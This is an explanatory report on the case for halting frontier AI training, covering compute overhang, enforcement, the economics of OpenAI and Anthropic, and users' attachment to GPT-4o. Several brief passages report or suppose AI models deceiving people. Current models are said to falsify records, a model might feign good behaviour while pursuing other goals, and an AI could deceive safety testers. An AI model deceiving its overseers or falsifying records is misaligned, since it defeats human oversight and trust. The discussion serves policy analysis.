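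Suppose that the computing power available for training grows fourfold a year, and that governments call a halt when the largest training run is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of Grok 4's. Without the halt, companies could train a model with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP after one year and another with 8 × 10²⁷ after two. If chipmakers keep building during a two-year halt, companies can go straight to 8 × 10²⁷ when it ends, sixteen times the previous largest run. They would skip the model in between and whatever they would have learned from it.

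A sixteenfold jump is only about three-fifths of a generation at the pace up to GPT-4, which was a hundredfold per generation. But the jump grows quickly with the length of the halt, and after five years it would be a thousandfold. Matthew Barnett had already raised this problem in a thread that a reader quotes in a comment under *Is it time for a pause?* (Piper, 2023). He accepted that governments could avoid the jump by lifting a ban slowly, but thought it risky to rely on this, since a war might lead the United States to drop its restrictions overnight.

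The best reply is that a halt would also cut investment in chips. Companies buy so many partly because they expect the next model to pay for them. According to the Epoch AI estimate, chip performance per dollar rises about 49% a year, so the same budget would buy only 2.2 times as much computation after two years. The rest of the sixteenfold increase would have to come from higher spending, which is harder to justify when nobody may train a larger model. Companies would still buy chips to serve customers with existing models, and could later use many of those chips for training. The overhang after two years would probably be well above twofold and well below sixteenfold, unless the halt also covered chip manufacture, as Karnofsky wanted.

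Better methods could also accumulate during a halt. Alexander expected a ban on large training runs to slow the discovery of such methods only slightly, since researchers could keep testing ideas on small models.

Companies could also use an overhang for safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that normally uses half its computing power to develop new models could wait a year, by which time it would have four times as much computing power, and then keep to the old schedule with only an eighth of it. The rest could go to safety research. This would require a speed limit after the halt, since companies would otherwise have a strong incentive to use all their computing power to get ahead.

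An overhang can also make violations harder to catch in time while the halt is still in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a rival that starts six months behind the leader and secretly continues development. At the start of the halt, the rival would need 12 months to catch up. Two years later, with more chips, it would need less than six. The other side would then have less than half as long to notice and respond, so inspections would have to become stricter as the halt went on.

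### Safety research without new models

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who argued against a pause in the 2023 debate, believed it would hold back alignment research, which it was meant to help, by depriving researchers of advanced models to experiment on. She also thought the theorising of the years before GPT-3 had done lasting damage by committing the field to ideas that led nowhere. Daniel Filan, another participant, objected that Bostrom's 2014 book got some things right and described something like the direction alignment research later took. *Why I'm not doing PauseAI* goes further than Belrose, predicting that if AI research stopped now, alignment work would become purely philosophical and never succeed.

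This was doubtful even in 2023. Piper, a journalist who supported slowing down, called that moment "an obvious golden age for alignment work", because researchers at last had models they could test for deception and try to correct. The few alignment researchers Alexander spoke to said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4.

Belrose's argument that a halt would leave researchers with too little to work on is much harder to defend now. The models that would remain in place can work for hours on their own, cooperate in large groups and falsify records. Researchers can try to reproduce each of these behaviours, find out what causes it and test whether a change in training removes it. A halt in 2026 would therefore leave them with far more to do than Belrose had in mind.

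Belrose also took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that alignment was going fairly well. Others answered that a model might learn to say nice things to the people in charge of it while pursuing different goals. The Hugging Face incident has made her optimism less common. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* notes that researchers sounded hopeful only a few weeks before the incident became public.

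A weaker version of Belrose's argument still holds. Even if researchers have plenty to study now, they may learn more from the next model. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once developers have the system they are worried about. In his more detailed scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after that point, compared with 5% or 10% a year beforehand. Research in those months would remove about 30% of the risk, which would take seven years at the 5% rate. Bostrom chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has tested them. If they are even roughly right, developers should save most of their waiting for a later model, which is an argument about when to halt.

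### A halt that never ends

Barnett's main objection in the debate was that people might not be able to control how long a halt lasted. Governments made the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests permanent, along with various bans on genetic engineering. Regulators can also nearly stop an activity without banning it, as they did with the construction of nuclear power plants in the United States. Barnett thought a long halt on AI would either collapse, releasing the overhang, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it.

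Bostrom suggests how this could happen without anyone intending it. Officials who have to approve a launch might say "not today" each time the date arrives, like a swimmer who keeps putting off a plunge into cold water. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to gain from waiting, and by the time they were old, a new group with its own reasons for delay would have replaced them. Some supporters of a halt would see little wrong with this. Holly Elmore, who leads protests against AI companies, told Alexander that she wanted a long pause partly so that people would not die if alignment turned out to be impossible.

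Barnett concluded that a halt probably could not become permanent without a global police state. Alexander was less sure. He wrote that people a century ago would have been surprised to learn that California had effectively banned building houses, and had done so without a police state. Barnett replied that the comparison fails because a housing ban can have exceptions, whereas a ban on AI in the United States achieves little if someone can train the same model in Switzerland.

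That reply works against Barnett's own objection. If a halt fails as soon as one capable country leaves, it is unlikely to last forever. Bostrom concedes that competition would probably prevent endless postponement, and worries mainly about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

In *AI pause*, Katja Grace describes people who have the opposite fear, that a halt could not last long. They believe the world has a limited amount of "pausing credit", enough for perhaps a few months, and should not use it too early. They also expect a public backlash if AI seems harmless after a halt begins. Grace finds this reasoning very questionable. If it were correct, though, Barnett would have little to fear, because the public would end an unnecessary halt long before it became permanent.

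A halt could still last too long. This danger is greatest if the halt works well, because a treaty that stops every country from training larger models leaves nobody able to show that they are safe. If superintelligence could prevent most deaths, each extra decade would mean the loss of more than 600 million lives among people alive today. Negotiators can reduce the danger by agreeing in advance on what would end the halt, but Barnett doubts that anyone could prove a new system safe if AI might hide its intentions.

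### Who would governments have to watch?

During an argument over enforcement at the DealBook Summit in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs (Constantin, 2026, *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but AI companies had blocked them for years, so it was time for "a more blunt intervention". His pause would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Companies could keep selling access to their existing models while making them more secure and helping to patch critical infrastructure.

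Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing such a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

For the next few years, Hodak is probably wrong. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on a reported 100,000 chips, which is too many to hide in a home. Governments would have to monitor chip factories, large data centres and a few companies, but not ordinary people. They already control nuclear material without searching every home. Hendrycks's exceptions would make inspections more intrusive, because inspectors would have to check what a company was training as well as how much computing power it was using, but only a small number of businesses would be affected.

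Hodak's objection gets stronger over time. As chips and training methods improve, people will need less equipment to train a given model. Alexander expects people will eventually be able to train a cutting-edge model on a laptop, though perhaps not for decades. Governments would then have to restrict ordinary computers or let the ban fail. An indefinite pause like Hendrycks's would eventually face this problem, but a pause of two or three years almost certainly would not.

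Alexander thinks governments would let a ban fail. He argues that many people dislike AI enough to support a ban but would turn against it once it interfered with their laptops or gaming computers. International treaties usually fail because countries do not sign or comply with them, and he considers it silly to worry that one would produce a world dictatorship. Bostrom, however, points out that a government might exempt its own security agencies, which would move AI work into the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on destructive uses. An international ban that also covered governments would avoid this, but it would need a stronger inspection body.

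### Choosing when to pause

Most of these costs depend on when a halt begins and how long it lasts. Alexander sorted the positions in the 2023 debate into five types:

| Position | What developers would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Stop for six months or somewhat longer | Chips pile up, and careful companies lose ground to careless ones |
| Surgical pause | Stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than their lead over rivals | They may not know when that moment has come, or how large their lead is |
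| Regulatory pause | Stop until an agency can test and license new models | An AI could deceive the testers, or be dangerous even during the tests |
| Total stop | Stop indefinitely | Better chips and methods eventually make a ban unenforceable |
| No pause | Carry on | Safety researchers gain no extra time |

The debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend a simple six-month pause, although the Future of Life Institute's letter had asked for one a few months earlier. People with very different aims had signed the letter as a compromise. Most participants also thought companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might not have stopped any training.

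In an essay written days after the letter came out, Piper argued that the pause would have held back mainly OpenAI while its rivals caught up. OpenAI might then have tried to regain its lead with an even larger training run than it had planned. Piper preferred to have outsiders test each new generation of models for dangerous abilities. She would have slowed development at once if it were up to her, but she thought the most important time to stop was when the next model would be powerful enough to make humans obsolete. Developers should then, in her view, take as long as they needed to work on alignment with the models they already had. She thought an earlier pause was useful mainly if it helped people recognise that moment and stop then.

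Bostrom reaches a similar view from the opposite direction. His motto, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means that developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then pause before they scale it up or release it widely. In one of his scenarios, that point is five years away and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is to get there immediately, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years. The length of the pause follows closely from his assumptions. He assumes that fast safety progress lasts for exactly 1.3 years, and many of the best pauses in his tables end exactly when one of his phases does. The calculation shows that developers should wait while safety research is going well, which few people would dispute, but it gives no independent evidence of how long that will be.

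Bostrom also differs from Piper in wanting to speed up development before the pause, whereas she would slow it down. His plan is riskier if developers misjudge when they have reached the dangerous stage, because they would get there sooner, with less safety research done, and might pass it without pausing.

A late pause also can't last longer than the leading company's lead unless its rivals agree to stop too. Bostrom likes the idea of a leader pausing alone, because such a pause needs no new government powers and ends by itself when someone catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. Gan's model is slightly more encouraging. In it, a rival six months behind would take 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because the rival learns less from copying as the gap closes.

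Alexander was willing to try a surgical or regulatory pause, and thought governments could start negotiating one without committing to it, then sign only if enough other countries did. A surgical pause could achieve the most in the least time, but companies would have to stop just when they expected their next model to be worth more than any before it.

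## How strong is the financial incentive to train the next model?

Some supporters of a halt hoped in 2023 that the world could stop at the models it already had and still grow rich from them. Businesses would find uses for GPT-4 and its rivals while a moratorium kept anyone from training a stronger model. The Future of Life Institute's letter called this an "AI summer", and Cleo Nardo called it an "AI Summer Harvest" on the forum LessWrong that spring.

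*No Summer Harvest* (2023), a reply on the same forum, argues that such a period would not last because whoever ended it would stand to make billions of dollars. The author claimed no expertise in economics and later abandoned part of the calculation. But the essay puts numbers on an objection that people usually make without any, so readers can check it against what companies have since earned and spent.

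### A billion-dollar model and a $500 billion gain

The author first estimated that GPT-4's successor would cost $1 billion. Traders on a prediction market gave an 80% chance that GPT-4 had cost more than $50 million. The author assumed ten times as much for the successor, added $100 million to pay 50 people $1 million a year each for two years, and rounded up from the total of $600 million. An update in April 2023 noted that Anthropic also expected to spend $1 billion on its next model.

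The author then estimated the benefit in two ways. Services made up 77.6% of a US economy worth $21 trillion, so a model that made service workers 3% more productive would add about $500 billion a year. The second estimate used a study by Eloundou and colleagues, which found that 19% of US workers could do at least half of their work in half the time with a language model. If half of those workers used a model and filled the time they saved with more work, each would produce 50% more. That would raise national output by 5%, or about $1 trillion.

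The author took the lower figure and assumed that the model's maker could keep only 1% of the gain. The maker would then receive $5 billion in the first year, or $4 billion after paying for the model. As a check, the author noted that Microsoft valued each percentage point of the search market at $2 billion, so a company could recover the model's cost by winning a small share of that market alone.

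The author thought some company would train the next model for the money even if it might be dangerous, because companies had knowingly done harm for profit before. Exxon suppressed its own research on climate change, and manufacturers kept selling leaded petrol despite signs that it was poisonous. Only governments could stop every such company, and the author doubted that the United States and China would agree to do so.

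The essay ends by observing that a harvest would make it more profitable to break the harvest. Once most businesses had built their work around existing models, a company with a better model would have customers waiting.

### The cost of running a model

One commenter objected that the author had left out the cost of running the model. A company trains a model once but pays for chips and electricity every time a customer uses it. The commenter cited industry analyst Dylan Patel's estimate that Google would need $100 billion of equipment to answer every search with ChatGPT. The author first replied that running costs would not change the conclusion, but later conceded that the estimate was "either too difficult to tell or (more likely) just completely incorrect."

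Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho estimated in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (2026) that OpenAI spent about two-thirds of its revenue on running its models while GPT-5 was its best one. At that rate, $5 billion in revenue leaves about $1.7 billion after running costs, and $0.7 billion after the $1 billion spent on training the model. Leaving out running costs would put the remainder at $4 billion.

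The 2023 essay's author also left out most of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released. If the essay's $500 million training run also needed $5 billion of research computing, the company would lose $3.3 billion in the first year. To break even that year, it would have to capture 3% of the $500 billion gain instead of 1%.

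Capturing 3% of $500 billion, or $15 billion, was realistic, since Anthropic alone took in more than that in the third quarter of 2026. The 2023 estimate was far too low for both revenue and costs, so neither error is enough to determine whether training is profitable.

### A better test

A company considering a new model should compare its profit with that model against its profit if it stands still. It gains by training if

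G₁ − D − L > G₀

G₁ is the revenue a company would earn with the new model, minus the cost of running its models. G₀ is the same figure if the company sold only the models it already has. D is the cost of developing the new model, and L is what the company expects to pay for any harm the new model does. All four cover the same period.

The 2023 essay also left out G₀, what the company would earn without a new model, so it counted everything the new model earned as a gain. But a company with a popular chatbot would keep some of its customers without a new model, and how many depends on whether its rivals also go without one.

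The table below applies the test to OpenAI and Anthropic, leaving out liability. The OpenAI figures come from Sevilla and colleagues, who counted research spending only for the four months before GPT-5's release. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives its revenue and computing costs for the following six months. G₀ is estimated by holding revenue at its level just before the period began, about $1 billion a month for OpenAI and $9 billion a year for Anthropic, and keeping each company's profit margin on running models at its 2025 level.

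| Billions of dollars (rounded) | OpenAI with GPT-5, August to December 2025 | Anthropic with models trained in 2025, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.0 | 16.3 |
| Cost of running models | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| Left over (G₁) | 2.0 | 7.3 |
| Left over if it stood still (G₀) | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Development cost (D) | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Gain from training (G₁ − D − G₀) | −4.3 | +1.4 |

GPT-5 did not earn back its $5 billion cost before OpenAI replaced it. It earned $2 billion in the four months before its replacement, and at that rate it would have needed ten months. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Even if OpenAI would have lost every customer without releasing GPT-5, so that the whole $2 billion counts as its return, the model fell $3 billion short.

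Anthropic's models pass within six months, even though the $8.9 billion is the company's whole computing bill, which includes work on later models. The gain is less certain than it looks in the table. The calculation leaves out salaries, and some customers would have arrived without a new model, as more businesses learned to use the old ones. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) also points out that Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

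A model can fail to earn back its cost within a few months and still be a good investment. Sevilla and colleagues note that the research behind GPT-5 probably helped with later models, and that visible progress attracts customers and investors. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, found that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. OpenAI could not have made its later models without the earlier work, so it makes more sense to judge the investment across the whole series of models.

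### Still losing money in 2026

OpenAI is still paying for that series with outside funding. In the third quarter of 2026, it had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from a loss of $10.1 billion the quarter before (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Revenue grew by about $3.3 billion between the two quarters, but costs grew by $4.1 billion. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion in stock compensation, 金融界 reports. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion.

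If running its models still takes two-thirds of revenue, OpenAI's other costs were about $14.2 billion in the quarter. To break even, it would need about $43 billion of revenue a quarter, more than four times what it had. If its revenue tripled each year, it would reach that level in about 16 months, but that would be enough only if those other costs stopped growing. They are unlikely to stop while OpenAI keeps developing larger models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that the company committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple the year before.

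Technology investors have accepted years of losses before. Sevilla and colleagues give the example of Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025 alone, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

Anthropic's finances are stronger. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*), and its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in that quarter to about $17 billion in the next. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts its adjusted operating profit for the third quarter at nearly $2 billion, an 11% margin.

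Yet Anthropic reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the same quarter. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) attributes this largely to computing costs, but computing cost less than $10 billion and revenue more than covered it. Mowshowitz's explanation of an even larger loss in the first half of the year is more convincing. Anthropic had raised money by issuing notes that investors could exchange for shares, and when its shares became more valuable, it had to record the increase as a loss. Much of the third-quarter loss probably has the same cause. If so, the loss is weak evidence about whether the next model will be profitable.

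### Whose gain is it?

A new model can make a company richer without making the industry richer. Suppose the model costs $5 billion to develop and brings in an extra $6 billion after running costs, so the company gains $1 billion. If $4 billion of that $6 billion comes from customers who would otherwise have paid a rival, the industry has spent $5 billion to earn an extra $2 billion.

In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI regained momentum with new models and lower prices while Anthropic's growth slowed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz links Anthropic's weaker quarter to the relative quality of its models and calls Astra impressive.

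But the two companies cannot have taken most of their growth from each other. Their combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. Some of the increase may have come from Google and other competitors, but people and businesses were also buying much more AI than before. A company that stopped training new models would therefore miss new business as well as lose existing customers.

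Society's gain from a model also includes the value that customers keep. They pay for a model only if they expect it to be worth more to them than its price, and they keep the difference. The 2023 essay assumed that they would keep 99% of the benefit. Their share matters for whether a halt would be good, but it doesn't add to a company's incentive to train a model, because the company responds to the part it can charge for.

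The same is true of harm. If a new model had a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage, the scale of harm Amodei fears from rogue agents, the expected cost to society would be $3 billion. If the company had to pay all of it, the $1 billion gain in the example above would become a $2 billion loss. In practice, a court might not hold the company responsible, and no company can pay more than it has. L is therefore smaller than the expected harm, and a company can profit from training a model that leaves everyone else worse off.

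Stricter liability would narrow this gap without banning anything. It would work best for damage a company could pay for without going bankrupt, and would do little about a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

### Would a halt for everyone raise profits?

Much of the pressure to train comes from competitors. A single company that stopped training would lose its customers to the others, but a halt that bound all of them might make AI companies more profitable. *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters* argues similarly that if investors stopped paying for new models, the companies would all go on selling their current ones for more than they cost to run.

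A reader of that post explains why companies lose money in the meantime. If a company charges customers twice what it costs to serve them, it can use half its chips for customers, and the income will pay for the other half, which it uses for research. But if its computing power triples every year, half its chips next year will be one and a half times as many as it has in total today. To use as much computing power for research this year as it will use for customers next year, it needs more chips than it owns, so it has to borrow or raise money. On this account, the losses come from growth and would end if the company's computing power stopped growing.

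Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much a halt could save. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If half of that went to developing new models (in 2025 the share was about 60%), ending all development would save around $5 billion a quarter and raise adjusted profit from a little under $2 billion to almost $7 billion.

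The saving would be much smaller if governments banned only the final training runs. Denain and Wu's figures imply that such a ban would have saved OpenAI about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. Companies would probably keep paying for experiments so that they would be ready when the ban ended.

Even with a complete halt, the extra profit might not last, because the leaders would have nothing better to offer once rivals had caught up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. According to the post on AI profits, independent providers charge about $3.48 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, while the leading companies charge $12 to $25 for output from their own models. If customers came to see the products as equally good, prices would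 fall towards the lower figure, and customers would get most of the money that companies had saved on training.

Prices might not fall that far. The leading models are probably larger and cost more to run, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that industries with only a few sellers often have high profits. Customers' reluctance to switch would also help keep prices up.

Companies have also signed contracts on the assumption that they will grow. Rubio-Licht reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, about $448 billion of it before the end of 2030. The spending through 2030 averages over $100 billion a year, compared with annualised revenue of some $68 billion in the third quarter. If revenue stopped growing, it would not cover these commitments, let alone salaries. Anthropic could end some of them early. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted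 by Willison (2026), Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. For contracts without such a clause, Anthropic would have to find other uses for the chips or persuade its suppliers to release it.

Shareholders have the most to lose from a universal halt, which could reduce a company's value even as it increased its profit. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it listed its shares, and that OpenAI was raising money at $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's target was about 190 times its adjusted annual profit at the third-quarter rate. Adding the $5 billion a quarter that it might save under a halt would lower that multiple to about 50, which is still very high for a company that could no longer improve its main product.

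### How free are the companies to choose?

Not all US companies have to put shareholders first. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its founders has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Outside shareholders therefore could not easily force Anthropic to train a model that its leaders thought too dangerous.

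Anthropic also has the money to wait. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion by the time of its filing and still had $131 billion.

But Anthropic does not intend to use this freedom to stop alone. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. He describes its central business plan as having AI improve AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Dave Karpf, a critic of the company, thinks its decision to list its shares shows the same priorities. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but adds, "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

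Anthropic's listing on 19 November raised a record $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It gave Anthropic more money to survive a halt, but it also brought in many new owners who bought shares expecting growth.

### Everyone else who is betting on growth

AI companies rent most of their computing power, so the businesses that supply it have also made large bets on the next model. Epoch AI's brief projects that the largest cloud and technology companies will spend $770 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that such spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to cover the difference by using savings, borrowing or finding investors.

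Companies spend most of the money for a data centre before it earns anything. A typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build and equip, and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Finished sites could still run existing models during a halt, so a halt would mostly harm plans for new sites and the chipmakers, construction workers and lenders who depend on those plans.

Some suppliers have tied themselves to their customers even more closely. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* reports that Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, agreed to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or the data-centre company Fluidstack stopped paying. This makes borrowing for new data centres cheaper, but it also exposes the suppliers to trouble at Anthropic. Microsoft depends on OpenAI as a customer. Cape Fear Advisors found that close to half of OpenAI's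 $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft.

Ordinary savers have a stake in AI through the stock market. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the market is tied to AI and that a record third of US wealth depends on those shares. If a halt cut the value of those shares by a fifth and nothing else changed, the whole market would fall by 8%. But "tied to AI" is a loose description that presumably includes companies such as Microsoft and Google, which would still have their other businesses.

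A government considering a halt would have to weigh these losses, and would hear about them from powerful companies. This is a stronger form of the 2023 argument, which involved a hypothetical company tempted by $4 billion. A halt now would threaten investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, held by people who have never trained a model.

### Evidence that the pressure is weaker than it looks

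AI companies and their backers have paid for election campaigns as well as lobbying, but this spending evidently could not guarantee the industry a friendly Congress. Groups funded by the industry did poorly in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Transformer. Local opponents of nearby data centres were also among the early supporters of a slowdown.

Investors do not always punish caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened.

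One morning's trading is weak evidence. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption may also have affected the price. Investors might also have liked the proposals in Amodei's announcement for regulating the whole industry. The shares were already volatile. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, reports that they reached $98.85 that morning, up about 8%, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before, so they must have risen about 10% from that low before the announcement.

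The six-week delay was also cheap. Anthropic's revenue grew by about $5 billion between the second and third quarters. If it kept growing by that much each quarter, and all the growth depended on new models, the delay would cost around $2.4 billion of revenue a quarter, part of which would have gone to running costs. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank can afford this. Investors may think it worthwhile if it prevents an expensive accident, but they could react very differently to an indefinite halt.

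The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 raises the possibility that investors will stop funding new models before any government bans them. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that Anthropic barely grew from July to September. He thought this was one reason for the collapse in the shares of CoreWeave and similar companies, which had borrowed tens of billions of dollars to rent out computing power. Rising interest rates were also making their debts more expensive.

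If lenders lost confidence, developers would have to train smaller models or wait longer between them. That would be an "AI summer" of a kind, since companies could keep selling what they had. But nobody would have agreed to it, and it would end when money became available again. Companies with large cash reserves or profits from other businesses could also keep training while weaker rivals stopped.

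## Does users' attachment to existing systems push towards new ones?

Another version of the incentive argument is about users instead of investors. On this view, people and businesses already depend on AI models, so they would resist a halt, and companies and governments would have to give in. In 2023, *No Summer Harvest* made a form of this argument about businesses.

Someone who depends on a model could want any of three things: to keep it, to get more of the same for less money, or to have something more capable. A halt to training would leave existing models in use, so people who want to keep one could do so. It would also do little to stop prices falling, because chips would keep improving, sellers would keep competing, and companies could still train smaller, cheaper models under the limit. Only people who want a model more capable than any that exists would go without.

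The best-documented case of dependence is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that the company retired twice.

### The two retirements of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from its release in May 2024 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users without warning. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some users complained that the change had disrupted their work. Others said they had lost a companion that had helped them through depression.

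By Sunday, Sam Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly removing models they relied on for work had been a mistake. Only paying subscribers could use the restored model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

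OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for a second time, on 13 February. The company said it had made its newer models warmer and easier to customise since the first retirement, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A petition to save the model gathered about 21,900 signatures, according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*, and some users built their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. OpenAI still removed the model, and this time it did not bring it back. Less than a month later, it also retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it had adjusted in response to the first protest, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

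The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people preferred GPT-4o, because most users could no longer choose it. If 5% of users paid for ChatGPT, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of the paying users, who still had the choice. With 700 million users, 0.1% is still 700,000 people. But that is a small share of OpenAI's customers, and the company had given them two weeks' notice and a friendlier replacement, whereas in August it had surprised everyone at once.

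### What the protesters asked for

Lai (2026), in *Please, don’t kill the only model that still feels human*, studied the first protest by collecting 1,482 English posts on X, from 381 accounts, that used the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and classified all of them. About 13% of the posts described relying on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described a personal bond with it. Some users had named their chatbot and felt that the new model was somebody else, including one who wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

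Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to mention users' rights (28% against 15%). Among posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 52%, but that is only 16 of 31 posts. Complaining about being forced to switch is also close to claiming a right to choose, so some overlap is unsurprising.

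A much larger study covers both retirements. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, gathered 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model sorted the 57,419 posts that were clear enough to classify. About 40% of these gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Wu allowed up to two reasons per post, and the most common were:

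| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal support with work or daily life, or a shared history | 11% |

Wu also classified the demands in the 27,560 posts that contained one. In 46% of these posts, people wanted OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions. In 42%, they wanted continued access to GPT-4o, and in 20%, they wanted more control over which model they used. None of Wu's nine specific kinds of demand was for a more capable model. Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about finding an alternative.

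The protesters therefore resisted the move to a new model because they wanted to keep an old one. If governments had halted frontier training before GPT-5, OpenAI would have had no successor to move them to. But most of them objected to losing GPT-4o, not to OpenAI building other models, so their protest doesn't make them supporters of a halt. One petition, *Demand OpenAI Preserve Permanent Access to GPT-4o for Paid Subscribers*, accepted GPT-5 as the default and asked for a setting that would let subscribers keep using GPT-4o indefinitely.

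These studies cannot show how common such feelings were, because they cover people who cared enough to post under a protest hashtag on one platform. The accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each. Wu's classification also needs more checking, since only one person has compared it with their own reading of 200 posts, and only for the reasons, not the demands. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) is a better guide to the general population. It found that one in ten US adults use chatbots for emotional support. People use them much more for searching and for work.

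Some people are attached to Anthropic's old models too. According to Platformer, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for models in Anthropic's Claude 3 family five days before GPT-5 came out.

### Was the old model really warmer?

Many protesters said that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, loneliness and self-harm. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an AI judge scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

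The average empathy scores ranged only from 8.73 to 8.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70). In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. Keeman and Keeman considered this result the most critical for safety.

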